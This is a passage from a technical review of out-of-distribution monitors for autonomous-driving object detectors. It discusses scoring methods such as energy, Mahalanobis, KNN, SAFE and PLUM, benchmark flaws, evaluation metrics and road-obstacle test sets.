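Distance may still be a good basis for a monitor, despite KNN's poor results in the table. In 2026, researchers compared nine widely used monitors on simulated and real driving images, which they altered with three weather effects and four adversarial attacks (small deliberate changes meant to fool a network). Monitors based on distances between features gave the best and most consistent results overall, with density models close behind. Results varied more for monitors that reconstruct the image and treat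 a poor reconstruction as a sign of unfamiliarity. In the benchmark by Keser and colleagues, KNN used features from a segmentation network trained only on Cityscapes, and those features may explain its poor results.

A monitor's performance also depends on the condition of the camera. *On the Robustness of Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods for Camera-based Systems* (2024), from Johannes Kepler University, covers image sensor degradation, dirt on the lens, bad weather and motion blur. All the monitors studied had weaknesses, and even changes to single pixels, which happen as a sensor ages, could noticeably affect their performance.

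A defective pixel will rarely stop a detector from finding other cars, but if it changes the monitor's scores, a threshold chosen when the car was new may later make the monitor raise false alarms or miss unfamiliar scenes. Developers would need to test the monitor with worn sensors and perhaps adjust the threshold during the car's life.

### Whether an alarm predicts an error

A detector may still work correctly on an unfamiliar image. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that testers should judge a monitor by whether it rejects wrong predictions, a task they call out-of-model-scope detection. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) uses the same criterion to choose thresholds.

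Guérin and colleagues illustrate the difference between detecting shifted images and catching errors with an image classifier that was right on 93.7% of its normal test images and on 80.4% after an increase in brightness. A monitor that flagged every brightened image and accepted every normal one would separate the two groups perfectly, but about four in five of its alarms would be for images the classifier got right, and it would accept the 6.3% of normal images the classifier got wrong. Their experiments on 27 OOD datasets showed that very good OOD results could give a false impression of safety, and that ranking monitors by those results did not identify the best one for catching errors.

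Comparing two sets of results on ACDC suggests a similar mismatch in driving. The first column of figures below shows how much accuracy YOLO11m lost in tests by Mahin and colleagues. The second shows the share of images flagged by Grounding DINO with a flow that Keser and colleagues had fitted to clear-weather images from ACDC.

| Condition | Accuracy lost by YOLO11m | Images flagged |
|---|---|---|
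| Fog | 0% | 92% |
| Rain | 24% | 65% |
| Snow | 24% | 96% |
| Night | 54% | 98% |

The monitor flagged nearly all the foggy images, although the detector lost no measured accuracy on them. It flagged fewer of the rainy images, on which the detector lost a quarter of its accuracy. The comparison is rough because the detector's losses also reflect the change of dataset. Most of ACDC's rain images show wet roads after rain, and these look more like clear weather than images taken through a lens covered in drops do.

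Keser and colleagues tested the link with errors more directly, though with segmentation networks instead of object detectors. They trained the networks on Cityscapes, ran them on street scenes from India and ranked those scenes by the monitor's score. They measured accuracy as the IoU of the predicted and true areas, averaged over the classes. One network scored 43.6 on all the images, 46.9 on the most familiar half and 49.4 on the most familiar quarter. The other two networks scored about four to five points higher on that quarter than on the full set.

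The score therefore carries some information about errors, but three quarters of the images is a lot to discard for a gain of about six points. The test also uses only the ranking of the images. At the benchmark's usual threshold, the same encoder and flow flagged almost every Indian image, so a car that relied on the alarm could have used almost none of them. A comparison with the segmentation network's own confidence would show whether the separate encoder adds anything.

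The clearest evidence for object detectors comes from Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch's *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026). They counted an image as a failure if a YOLOv8 detector missed even one person in it. They then used monitors to reject some images and measured the share of people the detector found in the rest. They set the rejection threshold for a 5% false alarm rate, where a false alarm means rejecting an image in which the detector had found everyone.

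Without a monitor, the detector found 64.3% of the people in the COCO test images. Three general OOD scores raised this only slightly, to between 65.1% and 65.5%. The monitor that Zimmermann and colleagues trained on examples of missed people raised it to 84.5%. This monitor compares the detector's internal features with those of the foundation model DINO and triggers an alarm when they don't match.

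Much of this advantage disappeared on unfamiliar kinds of image. Averaged over the six groups of COCO-O, 34.2% of people were found with the trained monitor and 32.8% with nearest-neighbour distance. Zimmermann and colleagues describe their lead on these images as large, but the gap is small. The distance score did better on sketches. In the weather group, the trained monitor reached 71.4% and the distance score 68.3%.

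The large gain on ordinary images may also come partly from rejecting crowded images. An image with twenty people is more likely to contain a missed person than an image with one, so a monitor trained on such failures can improve its result by rejecting crowded scenes. A car with this monitor might raise alarms on the streets with the most pedestrians.

### Small obstacles in ordinary scenes

An unusual sky can fill a third of an image and considerably change the feature vector that describes the whole scene, without affecting the road. A piece of cargo measuring 40 by 40 pixels covers less than 0.1% of a 2048 by 1024 image. If the encoder first shrinks the image to a quarter of its width, the cargo is only ten pixels wide, and its effect on the vector may be very small.

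GradNorm's results fit this explanation. It accepted only 6% of images with dense simulated fog but 94% of those with painted-in objects, and Keser and colleagues suggest that it responds more to changes across the whole image than to single objects. Encoders that divide the image into smaller patches might preserve more detail, but the evidence is mixed. In Keser and colleagues' tests with a Gaussian mixture, reducing the patches from 16 to 8 pixels lowered FPR95 on Lost and Found from 55% to 45% for one DINO encoder but raised it from 50% to 51% for a smaller one. Reporting the results by obstacle size would test the explanation more directly.

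Even a correct alarm does not give the planning software the obstacle's position. Segmentation methods can provide it by marking unfamiliar pixels, and *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk, 2025) reviews these methods for road obstacles. Keser and colleagues object that they still raise too many false alarms. They also argue that one unfamiliar region makes others likely, so the car should reprocess the whole image anyway. This second argument is convincing for fog, which affects most of the scene, but much less so for a mattress on an otherwise ordinary street, because the car needs the mattress's position to steer around it.

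## Scoring detected boxes as known or unknown

The detector runs as usual, and an extra calculation then assigns each detected box an out-of-distribution (OOD) score. If the score indicates an unknown object, the software can replace a label such as "pedestrian" with "unknown object" and keep the box's position, so the car gets a warning and knows where the object is. Objects the detector doesn't box get no score.

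### The benchmark introduced with VOS

In *VOS*, Du, Wang and colleagues (2022) set up the test that most later work uses. They train a Faster R-CNN on the ten classes of BDD100K or the twenty of Pascal VOC. They then run it on validation images from the same dataset to collect boxes on known objects, and on photographs from COCO and OpenImages to collect boxes on unknown objects. They checked these photographs by hand to exclude any that contained a trained class, which left 1,880 from COCO and 1,761 from OpenImages for the BDD100K detector.

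If a picture contains no object of a trained class, every box the detector draws on it must be wrong. The benchmark therefore counts all boxes on these pictures as OOD and all boxes on the validation images as ID. This makes the test easy to run, because nobody has to draw boxes around the unknown objects. However, Montoya and colleagues later found people in some of the pictures.

Lee, Park and Kang (2026) report in *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* that the BDD100K detector returns 206,339 boxes on the 10,000 validation images of street scenes, or about 21 per image. It returns only 2,382 boxes on the COCO images and 1,312 on the OpenImages images, or about one per image.

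Du and colleagues say they aim to make sure that a detected box really contains a known object, and that producing boxes for unknown objects is not their focus. A good result on the benchmark therefore means only that the boxes a detector returns are easier to trust.

### Calculating AUROC and FPR95

The benchmark uses the same two measures as the tests of whole-image monitors but applies them to boxes. Suppose a method gives 20 boxes on known objects the scores 1, 2, 3, up to 20, where a higher score means a better fit to the training data. Five boxes on unknown objects score 0.5, 1.5, 3.5, 6.5 and 12.5.

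FPR95 stands for "false positive rate at 95% true positive rate", where a positive is a box that the method accepts as known. The tester sets the threshold so that the method accepts 95% of the known boxes. Here that means 19 of the 20 known boxes, which puts the threshold at 2. Three of the five unknown boxes score higher than 2 and are also accepted as known, so the FPR95 is 60%.

For AUROC, the tester compares every known box with every unknown one, which makes 100 pairs. The unknown box with a score of 0.5 scores below all 20 known boxes, and the other four score below 19, 17, 14 and 8 of them. The known box therefore scores higher in 78 of the 100 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.78, which most papers write as 78. Random scores would give 50. AUROC stands for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of known boxes accepted against the share of unknown boxes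 accepted as the threshold varies. The area equals the share of pairs in which the known box scores higher.

Both measures can also be computed from ranks. The rank of an unknown box is the share of known boxes that score below it, so the five ranks here are 0, 0.05, 0.15, 0.30 and 0.60. Their average is 0.22, and AUROC is one minus this average. Two fifths of the ranks are 0.05 or lower, and FPR95 is one minus that fraction. Lee and colleagues build their method on these rank formulas.

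### Softmax, energy, distance and neighbour scores

The simplest score reuses a number that the detector already computes. Maximum softmax probability (MSP) is the largest class share:

S = max_k p_k

An object of a known class should give one class a much larger share than the others, while an unknown object should divide the shares more evenly. In practice, this separates boxes poorly because the detector has already discarded every box whose largest share was below the confidence threshold, which was 0.40 for BDD100K in the tests by Lee and colleagues. The remaining unknown objects therefore have a fairly high largest share, and MSP uses that same value to try to identify them as unknown.

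The energy score uses the raw values z before softmax turns them into shares:

E = −log( exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K) )

A low energy indicates a familiar object. In the earlier example, the detector's raw values were 1 for background, 3 for car and 0 for pedestrian, which gave car a share of 0.84. Adding 5 to all three values leaves every share unchanged, so MSP is still 0.84, but the energy over car and pedestrian falls from −3.05 to −8.05. Energy therefore keeps information about the overall size of the raw values, which softmax removes.

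Du and colleagues justify the score by comparing two formulas for the probability of class y given image x. Probability theory gives p(x, y) / p(x), and softmax gives exp(z_y) divided by the sum of all the exponentials. If the numerators correspond, the sum corresponds to p(x), the density of the training data at x, up to an unknown factor. Ordinary training does not enforce this correspondence, because it constrains only the softmax probabilities, which stay the same when a constant is added to all the raw values z_y. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether familiar objects get larger raw values.

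Other scores ignore the class outputs and use the feature vector h, the list of numbers that the network computes for a box just before those outputs. The Mahalanobis score measures the distance from h to the nearest class average μ_k in the training data, taking into account how much the features normally vary:

D(h) = min_k (h − μ_k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_k)

Σ is the covariance matrix shared by all classes. It describes how the features spread around their class averages. Suppose h has just two numbers, which vary independently among cars with standard deviations of 3 and 1. A box that differs from the average car by 3 in only the first number has a D of 1, because cars often differ by that much. A box that differs by 3 in only the second number has a D of 9.

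This works well if each class's boxes form a single cluster and the clusters have roughly the same shape, but cars seen from behind and from the side may form two. The nearest-neighbour score (KNN) avoids this assumption by measuring the distance from h to the k-th closest box in the training data. With a larger k, one odd training box is not enough to make everything near it seem familiar. *SAFE* (Wilson, Fischer and colleagues, 2022) used k = 100 in its tests, the setting that gave the best results observed.

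These scores need no retraining, but some use features that not every detector provides. Montoya and colleagues could apply only output-based scores such as MSP and energy to YOLOv8, because it has no separate feature vector for each box.

### SAFE

Wilson and colleagues train a small second network on features from earlier in the detector, taken from four layers of ResNet-50, a common backbone. In each of these layers, a residual connection adds an earlier signal back in, which tends to preserve differences between inputs. Batch normalisation then rescales the result with averages from the training data and can produce unusually large values when the input is unfamiliar. To get examples of abnormal features, the researchers change every pixel of a training image slightly in the direction that increases the detector's error. They extract features for the same boxes from the clean and altered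 images, join each box's features from the four layers into one vector, and train the second network to tell clean features from altered ones. When the detector is in use, the second network's output, between 0 and 1, is the OOD score. The detector stays unchanged, and the training uses no pictures of unknown objects.

### Comparing each box with boxes of the same kind

These methods usually apply one threshold to every box. Lee and colleagues argue that this is a mistake, because the scores of known objects also depend on the size of the box and whether the image border cuts it off. A distant car, for example, may get a poor score only because it covers few pixels.

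They illustrate the effect with invented numbers. Half of the boxes are small and half are large. For known objects, the distance to the training data averages 10 in small boxes and 0 in large ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. Unknown objects are 2 further away in both groups, so they average 12 in small boxes and 2 in large ones. A single threshold of 11.28 accepts 95% of all known boxes. It rejects 10% of the small known boxes and almost none of the large ones. It catches about three quarters of the small unknown objects but none of the large ones, because their average distance is far below the threshold.

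The AUROC with this single threshold scale is 71. Half of all known-unknown pairs contain boxes of the same size, and 92% of those are ranked correctly. Another quarter pair a large known box with a small unknown one and are nearly always ranked correctly. The last quarter pair a small known box with a large unknown one and are nearly always ranked incorrectly. The total is 0.5 × 0.92 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 0, or 0.71. Comparing each box only with boxes of its own size raises the AUROC to 92 and lowers FPR95 from 62% to 36%, without changing the distances.

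Their method, PLUM, applies this idea to the output of an ordinary detector in four steps.

1. It takes the feature map from the last stage of the backbone, averages it inside the box, and scales the resulting 2,048 numbers to a vector of length one.
2. It computes the Mahalanobis distance from this vector to the nearest class average. The averages come from the detector's own boxes on training images, so this step requires no human labels.
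3. It assigns the box to one of eight groups, made up of four size levels with and without contact with the image border. The size levels change where the square root of the box's area reaches 112, 224 and 448 pixels. Within each group, it also corrects the score for any remaining trend with size.
4. It ranks the corrected score against those of reference boxes from the same group.

With S as the corrected score (higher for more familiar boxes) and n reference boxes in the group, the rank is

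u = (1 + number of reference boxes with a score of S or lower) / (n + 1)

Suppose a group has 199 reference boxes and three of them score as low as the new box or lower. The new box's rank is 4/200, or 0.02, so a test at the 5% level marks it as unknown. Lee and colleagues show a giraffe that the Pascal VOC detector labelled "horse" with a confidence of 0.96. The giraffe's PLUM rank was 0.002, while a real horse's was 0.92. But the method failed on a zebra, which looked enough like a horse to pass as known.

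### Results on BDD100K

Lee and colleagues reran most of the existing methods on the same Faster R-CNN and the same boxes. VOS is an exception because it retrains the detector with synthetic outliers and so produces its own boxes. Lower FPR95 and higher AUROC are better.

| Method | FPR95, COCO | FPR95, OpenImages | AUROC, COCO | AUROC, OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 80.8% | 79.0% | 75.9 | 77.1 |
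| Energy | 60.0% | 56.0% | 77.5 | 79.2 |
| Mahalanobis | 57.0% | 59.5% | 88.1 | 87.1 |
| KNN | 42.5% | 39.4% | 90.1 | 90.8 |
| VOS | 45.9% | 37.0% | 86.5 | 88.7 |
| SAFE | 23.9% | 14.0% | 92.0 | 95.3 |
| PLUM | 24.4% | 13.9% | 95.1 | 97.5 |

The distance scores do better than MSP and energy on AUROC, although Mahalanobis has no clear advantage over energy on FPR95. KNN, which requires no training, does about as well as VOS. SAFE and PLUM clearly outperform the rest. PLUM has the higher AUROC, but at the 95% threshold the two accept nearly the same share of unknown boxes. SAFE's figures should be read with some caution, because Lee and colleagues found that it also separates the two sets of images when the boxes contain no object.

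Differences of a few points between papers mean little. Wilson and colleagues measured an FPR95 on the COCO pictures of 33% for SAFE and 47% for KNN, which are nine and about five points worse than in the table. The ranking can also change with the detector's training data. With the Pascal VOC detector, Mahalanobis had an FPR95 of 97% on the COCO pictures, slightly worse than guessing. PLUM had 44%, close to the 46% for VOS.

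Even with the best results, the method would raise many false alarms on the road. The threshold rejects 5% of known boxes, and a BDD100K image has about 21 boxes, so the method would mark roughly one ordinary car, sign or pedestrian per image as unknown. Real unknown objects are much rarer, so most alarms would be false. A stricter threshold that rejects only 1% of known boxes would still raise a false alarm in about one image in five, and it would miss more unknown objects. Lee and colleagues suggest, as future work, combining the scores of the same object over several frames.

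It also matters which boxes these false alarms affect. Lee and colleagues applied the 5% test to PLUM's backbone distances in several ways and measured the share of known boxes the test rejected in each of the eight groups. The table shows AUROC and FPR95 averaged over the two sets of pictures.

| Reference boxes for the rank | AUROC | FPR95 | False alarms across groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| All boxes together | 94.4 | 38.8% | 0–36.6% |
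| Same size level | 96.2 | 19.3% | 3.4–36.2% |
| Same size level and border contact | 95.9 | 22.0% | 2.6–5.3% |
| Full PLUM, with size correction | 96.3 | 19.1% | 2.6–5.8% |

With one reference distribution, the test rejects 5% of known boxes overall, but more than a third in one group and none in another. Small boxes away from the border make up 87% of the total and therefore largely determine the threshold. Grouping by size halves FPR95 but leaves the rejection rate in the worst group almost as high, because small boxes at the border still differ from other small boxes. A cyclist entering the picture from the side can produce a small box at the border. Grouping by border contact as well brings the rejection rate in every group close to 5%. PLUM spreads false alarms evenly across the groups without reducing their total number.

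Fairer grouping can worsen benchmark results. With Deformable DETR, another detector trained on BDD100K, grouping reduced average AUROC from 95.8 to 94.4 and raised FPR95 from 24.6% to 28.3%. Only 2.7% of the known boxes touched the image border, compared with about a third of the boxes on COCO and OpenImages pictures. Rating boxes that touch the border as more likely to be unknown therefore gives good results on this benchmark without recognising any object. PLUM does not benefit from this, so its lower AUROC is probably the better estimate of how well it recognises unknown objects.

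### Why layers trained for the known classes separate unknown objects worse

PLUM and the ordinary Mahalanobis score both measure distances to class averages, but use features from different parts of the network. In Faster R-CNN, the backbone passes its features to a feature pyramid, which combines them at several scales. The box head, which consists of two more layers, then prepares each box's features for classification. Lee and colleagues call the point before the feature pyramid the task boundary, because every layer after it serves only to detect and classify objects of the trained classes.

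Training doesn't require those layers to preserve details that don't help with this task. Suppose a detector has to distinguish only cars from pedestrians, and can do so by upright shape alone. The box head can then discard fur, antlers and the number of legs without losing accuracy on the training data. If a deer facing the camera has an upright outline, its features after the box head may be almost the same as a pedestrian's. No distance formula applied to those features can then separate the two.

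Lee and colleagues tested this by applying PLUM's distance to different layers of the BDD100K detector. The results are again averages over COCO and OpenImages.

| Layer | AUROC, one reference | AUROC, PLUM's groups | FPR95, PLUM's groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backbone, stage 2 | 53.5 | 89.6 | 51.6% |
| Backbone, stage 3 | 51.8 | 92.3 | 38.9% |
| Backbone, stage 4 | 78.2 | 94.9 | 30.0% |
| Backbone, stage 5 | 94.4 | 96.3 | 19.1% |
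| Box head, layer 1 | 84.4 | 88.2 | 62.0% |
| Box head, layer 2 | 87.8 | 86.6 | 70.2% |
| Raw class outputs | 86.8 | 84.1 | 55.2% |

Separation between known and unknown boxes improves up to the last backbone stage and drops sharply in the box head. Early stages mostly represent edges and textures rather than whole objects. The last backbone stage represents objects and comes before the layers specialized for the listed classes. The Pascal VOC detector, for which Lee and colleagues also measured the feature pyramid, shows the same drop. Its AUROC with PLUM's groups fell from 93.0 at the last backbone stage to 82.3 in the pyramid and 65.0 at the end of the box head.

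Du and colleagues concluded that the last layer before the class outputs was the best place for their method, because deeper features separate the classes better. But they compared that layer only with the one just before it, and both are in the box head, so their result doesn't conflict with the finding that the backbone is better than either.

Other experiments mostly support using earlier features. On a cleaned version of the benchmark, Montoya and colleagues tested LaRD, a group of distance and density scores that use an intermediate layer. With the BDD100K detector, LaRD had an FPR95 of 16% on COCO pictures, compared with 49% for Mahalanobis and 64% for energy. The LaRD figure is the best of three variants, which gives it an advantage, but the gap is large. With the Pascal VOC detector the order reversed, and LaRD accepted far more unknown boxes than energy did. Uneven box sizes may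 have hidden the information in LaRD's features, as they did with PLUM's. On Pascal VOC, PLUM's backbone distance had an AUROC of only 74.2 when all boxes shared one reference, and 93.0 with the groups.

The choice of layers within the backbone seems to matter less than using the backbone at all. In the Pascal VOC test with OpenImages pictures, Wilson and colleagues measured an FPR95 of 20% with SAFE's four chosen layers and 27% with all 60 convolutional layers they considered. Random sets of 16 other layers did much worse, at 66%.

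Discarded details may not fully explain the backbone's advantage. Backbones usually start from weights trained on ImageNet, whose thousand classes include many animals and household objects, and this earlier training may be why their features describe a giraffe well. The pictures of unknown objects also differ in style from street scenes, and early layers can detect this difference. Stage 2 of the backbone describes little more than local patterns, yet it reaches an AUROC of 89.6 with PLUM's groups, higher than either layer of the box head. Testers could separate these explanations by training a backbone from scratch and by placing the unknown objects in ordinary street scenes.

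### When the limit on false alarms holds

PLUM's ranks come with a mathematical guarantee. If a box contains a known object, the probability that PLUM gives it a rank of α or less is at most α in each of the eight groups:

P(u ≤ α | known object, group g) ≤ α

The proof relies on exchangeability, which means that swapping any of the boxes, including the new one, wouldn't change the probabilities. With 199 reference boxes, the new score is therefore equally likely to take any of the 200 positions from lowest to highest. Its rank is 0.05 or less only if it is among the lowest ten, and the chance of that is 10 in 200. The guarantee holds even if the scores are random numbers, so it limits false alarms but doesn't ensure that the method will catch any unknown objects.

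The guarantee also holds only on average over possible sets of reference boxes. Two groups of very large boxes in BDD100K have only 68 and 97 reference boxes. With 68, the actual false-alarm rate at the 5% level has a standard deviation of about 2.4 percentage points across possible reference sets. A 1% test cannot flag anything in that group, because the lowest possible rank is 1/69, or 1.4%.

Exchangeability can fail even without a change of scene. PLUM takes its reference boxes from the detector's training images, so their features may fit the class averages better than the features of new boxes. When Lee and colleagues checked this on the validation images, the false-alarm rate at the 5% level was at most 5.8% in any BDD100K group and 7.5% in any Pascal VOC group. The effect therefore seems small when new images resemble the training images.

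Fog or another city can break the assumption much more seriously. A car in fog is still a known object, but its features may be further from the class averages than those of the reference cars. Suppose the scores in a group follow a bell curve and fog lowers all of them by one standard deviation. A threshold that used to reject 5% of known boxes would then reject 26%, or 64% if the scores fell by two standard deviations. Lee and colleagues prove a second bound that remains valid after such a change. It equals α plus an extra term, which is the share of new known boxes below a score minus the share of reference boxes below it, taken at the relevant score where this difference is largest. Developers can't calculate this term before the car encounters the new conditions, because they need known boxes from those conditions.

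BDD100K contains night scenes and several kinds of weather, but the 5% limit on false alarms is guaranteed only over a whole mixture of conditions in the same proportions as the reference images. If night scenes are a minority of that mixture, the false alarm rate could be well above 5% at night and below it by day. Separate reference boxes for night and fog would fix this in principle, but the car would first have to recognise which condition it is in, as it would with separate confidence thresholds.

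False alarms may also come in clusters. The calculations treat boxes as independent, but all the boxes in one image share the same light, lens and weather. An average of one false alarm per image could mean one in nearly every image, or none for most of a drive and twenty per image in fog.

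## Measuring whether unknown objects are found and located

AUROC and FPR95 do not count objects that the detector fails to box. To count them, testers need images in which people have drawn boxes around the unknown objects. They also have to avoid several flaws that researchers have found in the benchmark Du and colleagues introduced with VOS.

### What box scores leave out

Montoya and colleagues illustrate the problem with a picture in which the detector misses the camels and wrongly reports a car. If the scoring method flags the "car" box as unfamiliar, the benchmark counts this as a success, although the system found none of the camels. The BDD100K detector drew no box in 59% of the OpenImages pictures, so its AUROC and FPR95 on that set describe only the other 41%.

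The benchmark doesn't measure how accurately the boxes are placed, either. Lee and colleagues moved the edges of every box at random by up to a quarter of its width or height. The moved boxes had an average IoU of 0.64 with the originals, yet the AUROC of their method, PLUM, fell by at most 0.6 points. This tolerance is useful because detectors often place boxes imprecisely, but it also makes a high AUROC weak evidence that the boxes would guide a car around an obstacle.

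### Known objects in the "unknown" pictures

Besides the people that Montoya and colleagues found, the benchmark's supposedly unknown pictures contain dining tables, which are one of the Pascal VOC detector's twenty known classes. In several pictures of laid tables, the human-drawn boxes mark only the spoons, knives, glasses and food, so the benchmark counts a correct detection of the table as a mistake.

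Wu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Real-time Object Detection*, estimated how often the benchmark's OpenImages pictures contain objects of the trained classes. They searched the 1,852 pictures with a detector that recognises over 500 classes and found 220 such objects in 104 pictures (5.6%). These objects made up 13.8% of everything the BDD100K detector found in the set and 12.8% of what the Pascal VOC detector found. Their share of detections is probably higher than their share of pictures because detectors are good at finding the classes they were trained on and draw few boxes on anything else. By this estimate, the known objects raised FPR95 by 5.6 percentage points with BDD100K and 9.9 with Pascal VOC, so the methods were somewhat better than their published results indicated.

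These figures depend on the detector that searched for the known objects, which makes its own errors. Montoya and colleagues checked the pictures manually and got a similar but slightly lower count for the BDD100K detector. They removed 66 of the 1,761 OpenImages pictures (3.7%) and seven of the 1,880 from COCO. The problem has been worse in image classification. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) reports that in some of the usual test sets for classifiers trained on ImageNet, more than half of the supposedly unknown images contained objects of a known class.

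The reverse error also occurs, because some validation images contain unlabelled unknown objects and the benchmark counts any box on them as a box on a known object. Wu and colleagues estimate that 16.5% of the BDD100K validation images and 8.7% of the Pascal VOC ones contain at least one unknown object. Suppose a tester collects 1,000 boxes from street scenes, and 30 of them are really on wheelie bins and other unknown objects. A good method gives these 30 boxes the lowest scores. If the tester sets the threshold to accept 950 boxes, the 50 rejected boxes include all 30 unknown objects and only 20 of the 970 boxes on known objects, or about 2% instead of the intended 5%. The threshold is then too permissive, and the method accepts more unknown boxes in the other pictures than it should.

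Known objects that look unusual also make the threshold more permissive. When Wu and colleagues removed such objects from the Pascal VOC images, for example birds with rare shapes or colours, the FPR95 of nearest-neighbour distance on the OpenImages pictures fell from 54% to 45%. They recommend reporting results with and without these objects. The results that include them are more relevant for a car, because its detector should accept an oddly shaped van as a van.

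### Telling two datasets apart

The known and unknown boxes in the benchmark come from different image collections, so a method could separate them by the style of the photographs. Lee and colleagues tested whether PLUM does this. For each detected box, they placed a box of the same size at a random position in the same image, where it overlapped no detection, and calculated the AUROC for these background boxes. If a score responds only to objects, its AUROC on these boxes should be 50, which is chance level.

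With the BDD100K detector, PLUM stayed within six points of 50. With the Pascal VOC detector and OpenImages pictures, it reached 73.5, compared with 94.5 on the detected boxes, so in that pairing it can partly tell the two collections apart without looking at a detected object. Subtracting 73.5 from 94.5 does not show how much of the 94.5 is due to the objects, because a method may use both the object and other differences between the collections on the same box.

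The check may also exaggerate the problem. The background boxes overlap no detection, but detectors overlook many unknown objects, so some of the boxes in the OpenImages pictures probably contain one. A low score for such a box would be correct. Also placing the boxes away from every human-labelled object would reduce this uncertainty, though only as far as the labels are complete.

Another way to remove differences of style is to take the known and unknown objects from the same collection. Lee and colleagues cite work in which Caldarella, Ricci and Aljundi took both from COCO and found that the advantage of VOS over other methods largely disappeared.

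### Unknown recall, unknown precision, unknown AP and nOSE

Which images should replace the flawed ones depends on what the tester wants to know. Wu and colleagues built two new sets of 1,000 images each, one with objects that resemble the trained classes and one with very different objects or none. They filtered out known objects with an open-vocabulary detector, which looks for whatever classes a text prompt names. They then count the boxes that a detector draws on these images, and the ideal count is zero. This measure is sensible for a developer who wants to stop the detector from reporting cars where there are none, but a detector that overlooks every deer would also get a perfect result.

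Open-set object detection, a separate line of research that Dhamija and others first formalised in 2020, aims to locate the unknown objects as well. Montoya and colleagues apply its measures to the box scores described earlier. Let U be the number of labelled unknown objects, and suppose the system locates T of them with a box marked "unknown" and E of them with a box that keeps a known class. It also draws F boxes marked "unknown" that match no labelled object. Then

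unknown recall = T / U

unknown precision = T / (T + F)

nOSE = E / U

Their paper introduces normalised open-set error (nOSE). Earlier work reported only the count E, which grows with the number of objects in the test set and so can't be compared between sets. If each object counts once, unknown recall and nOSE add up to less than 100%, and the remainder is the share of unknown objects that the system did not detect at all. Unknown AP treats "unknown" as a single class and measures the area under its precision-recall curve, as ordinary AP does for a known class such as cars.

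Two invented systems show how the two kinds of measure can give very different results. Both are tested on the same 100 labelled unknown objects. System A draws boxes on 30 of the objects and ten more on wall or shadow. Its scoring method marks 27 of the 30 boxes on objects as unknown and accepts the other three as known. It also marks nine of the ten boxes on wall or shadow as unknown. System B uses a lower confidence threshold and draws boxes on 60 of the objects and 40 boxes elsewhere. Its scoring method marks 45 of the 60 and 30 of the 40 as unknown.

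AUROC depends on how the boxes rank among known objects. Suppose that in both systems the boxes marked as unknown have an average rank of 0.02 and the accepted boxes have an average rank of 0.30. System A's overall average rank is then (36 × 0.02 + 4 × 0.30) / 40 = 0.048, which gives an AUROC of about 95.

| Measure | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 95 | 91 |
| FPR95 | 10% | 25% |
| Unknown recall | 27% | 45% |
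| nOSE | 3% | 15% |
| Overlooked | 70% | 40% |
| Unknown precision | 75% | 60% |
| Unknown AP, if precision is constant | 0.20 | 0.27 |

System A scores better on AUROC and FPR95 but misses 70 of the 100 objects. System B locates and correctly marks 18 more objects, and it draws boxes around another 12 but gives them the wrong name. A wrongly named box may still make the car brake. System B also raises more false alarms, so a developer would have to decide whether finding the additional objects is worth the extra false alarms.

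The table also shows why nOSE is misleading on its own. System A has the lower error mainly because it draws few boxes, and a detector that drew none would have an nOSE of zero.

Unknown precision also misses some errors in the pictures that Montoya and colleagues use. The pictures contain no known objects, so the measure can't fall when a system would mark an ordinary car as unknown. A system that marked every box as unknown would have an nOSE of zero and the highest recall its detector allows. The benchmark prevents this by requiring each scoring method to accept 95% of the known boxes from the ordinary test images. Because the pictures contain no known objects, the benchmark also leaves out wilderness impact, another open-set measure, which compares the number of unknown objects reported as known classes with all detections of known classes.

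### Near, far and farther objects

Montoya and colleagues built their 7,767-image benchmark, FindMeIfYouCan, by cleaning the set of images Du and colleagues had chosen and adding new ones. For the Pascal VOC detectors, they sorted the images by how much the unknown objects resemble the classes the detectors had learned. They did this first by label and then by eye. The near sets contain 2,082 images with objects such as foxes, leopards, zebras, laptops and beds, which resemble the known classes dog, cat, horse, television and couch. The far sets contain 2,117 images without such objects.

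The third group, "farther", contains 3,568 images for testing detectors trained on BDD100K. It is not divided into near and far because all of its images differ a great deal from street scenes. In a check using CLIP's image encoder, BDD100K was less similar to its test images than Pascal VOC was to its own.

They tested YOLOv8, RT-DETR and two versions of Faster R-CNN (one trained with VOS), each with several scoring methods. On the near sets, the systems located about 14% of the unknown objects on average and marked them as unknown, and some methods reached about 20%. On the farther sets, the share was about 9% for scores that use only features and about 3% for scores that use the class outputs, alone or combined with features. Near objects also had the highest nOSE. Unknown precision was high on the near sets but dropped sharply on the farther ones, where many of the boxes marked as unknown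 matched no labelled object.

AUROC and FPR95 showed no clear trend across the three groups, so a tester who looked only at them would have missed that recall fell by a third or more between the near and farther groups.

Researchers find the reverse order in image classification, where unknown classes that resemble the known ones are harder to recognise as unknown. Montoya and colleagues suggest that the need to locate objects explains the difference. A detector trained on horses will usually draw a box around a zebra, which the scoring method can then assess, but it may draw no box around a lamp.

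The near and far results are directly comparable because the same detectors were tested on both. The farther results come from detectors that were trained on different data and have a lower AP on their known classes (31 instead of 49 for Faster R-CNN), so part of the drop may be due to the detectors. The gap between 3% and 9% also needs some care because the averages for the two kinds of score cover different detectors, as YOLOv8 has results only for the output scores.

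The labelled objects include spoons and plates of food photographed indoors, which no driving system needs to find, so a recall of 3% to 9% does not mean that a car would miss more than nine in ten obstacles. The unfamiliar style of the photographs and the choice of confidence threshold also affect recall, just as they affect the share of pictures without a box.

Incomplete labels affect the open-set measures too. A system's precision falls when it correctly marks an unlabelled lamp as unknown. Nobody can label everything in a photograph of a cluttered room, so Montoya and colleagues recommend reporting AUROC and FPR95, which don't require every object to be labelled, alongside the new measures.

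### Obstacles on real roads

Several test sets show unusual objects in real road scenes. Most started as tests for segmentation, where a model marks every pixel as normal or anomalous. *OoDIS* (Nekrasov, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) compares them and combines three into a test for detectors. The table gives the number of test images and labelled objects. In the older segmentation sets, objects that touch can count as one.

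| Test set | Year | Test images | Labelled objects | Origin of the objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fishyscapes Lost and Found | 2019 | 275 | about 165 | Staged |
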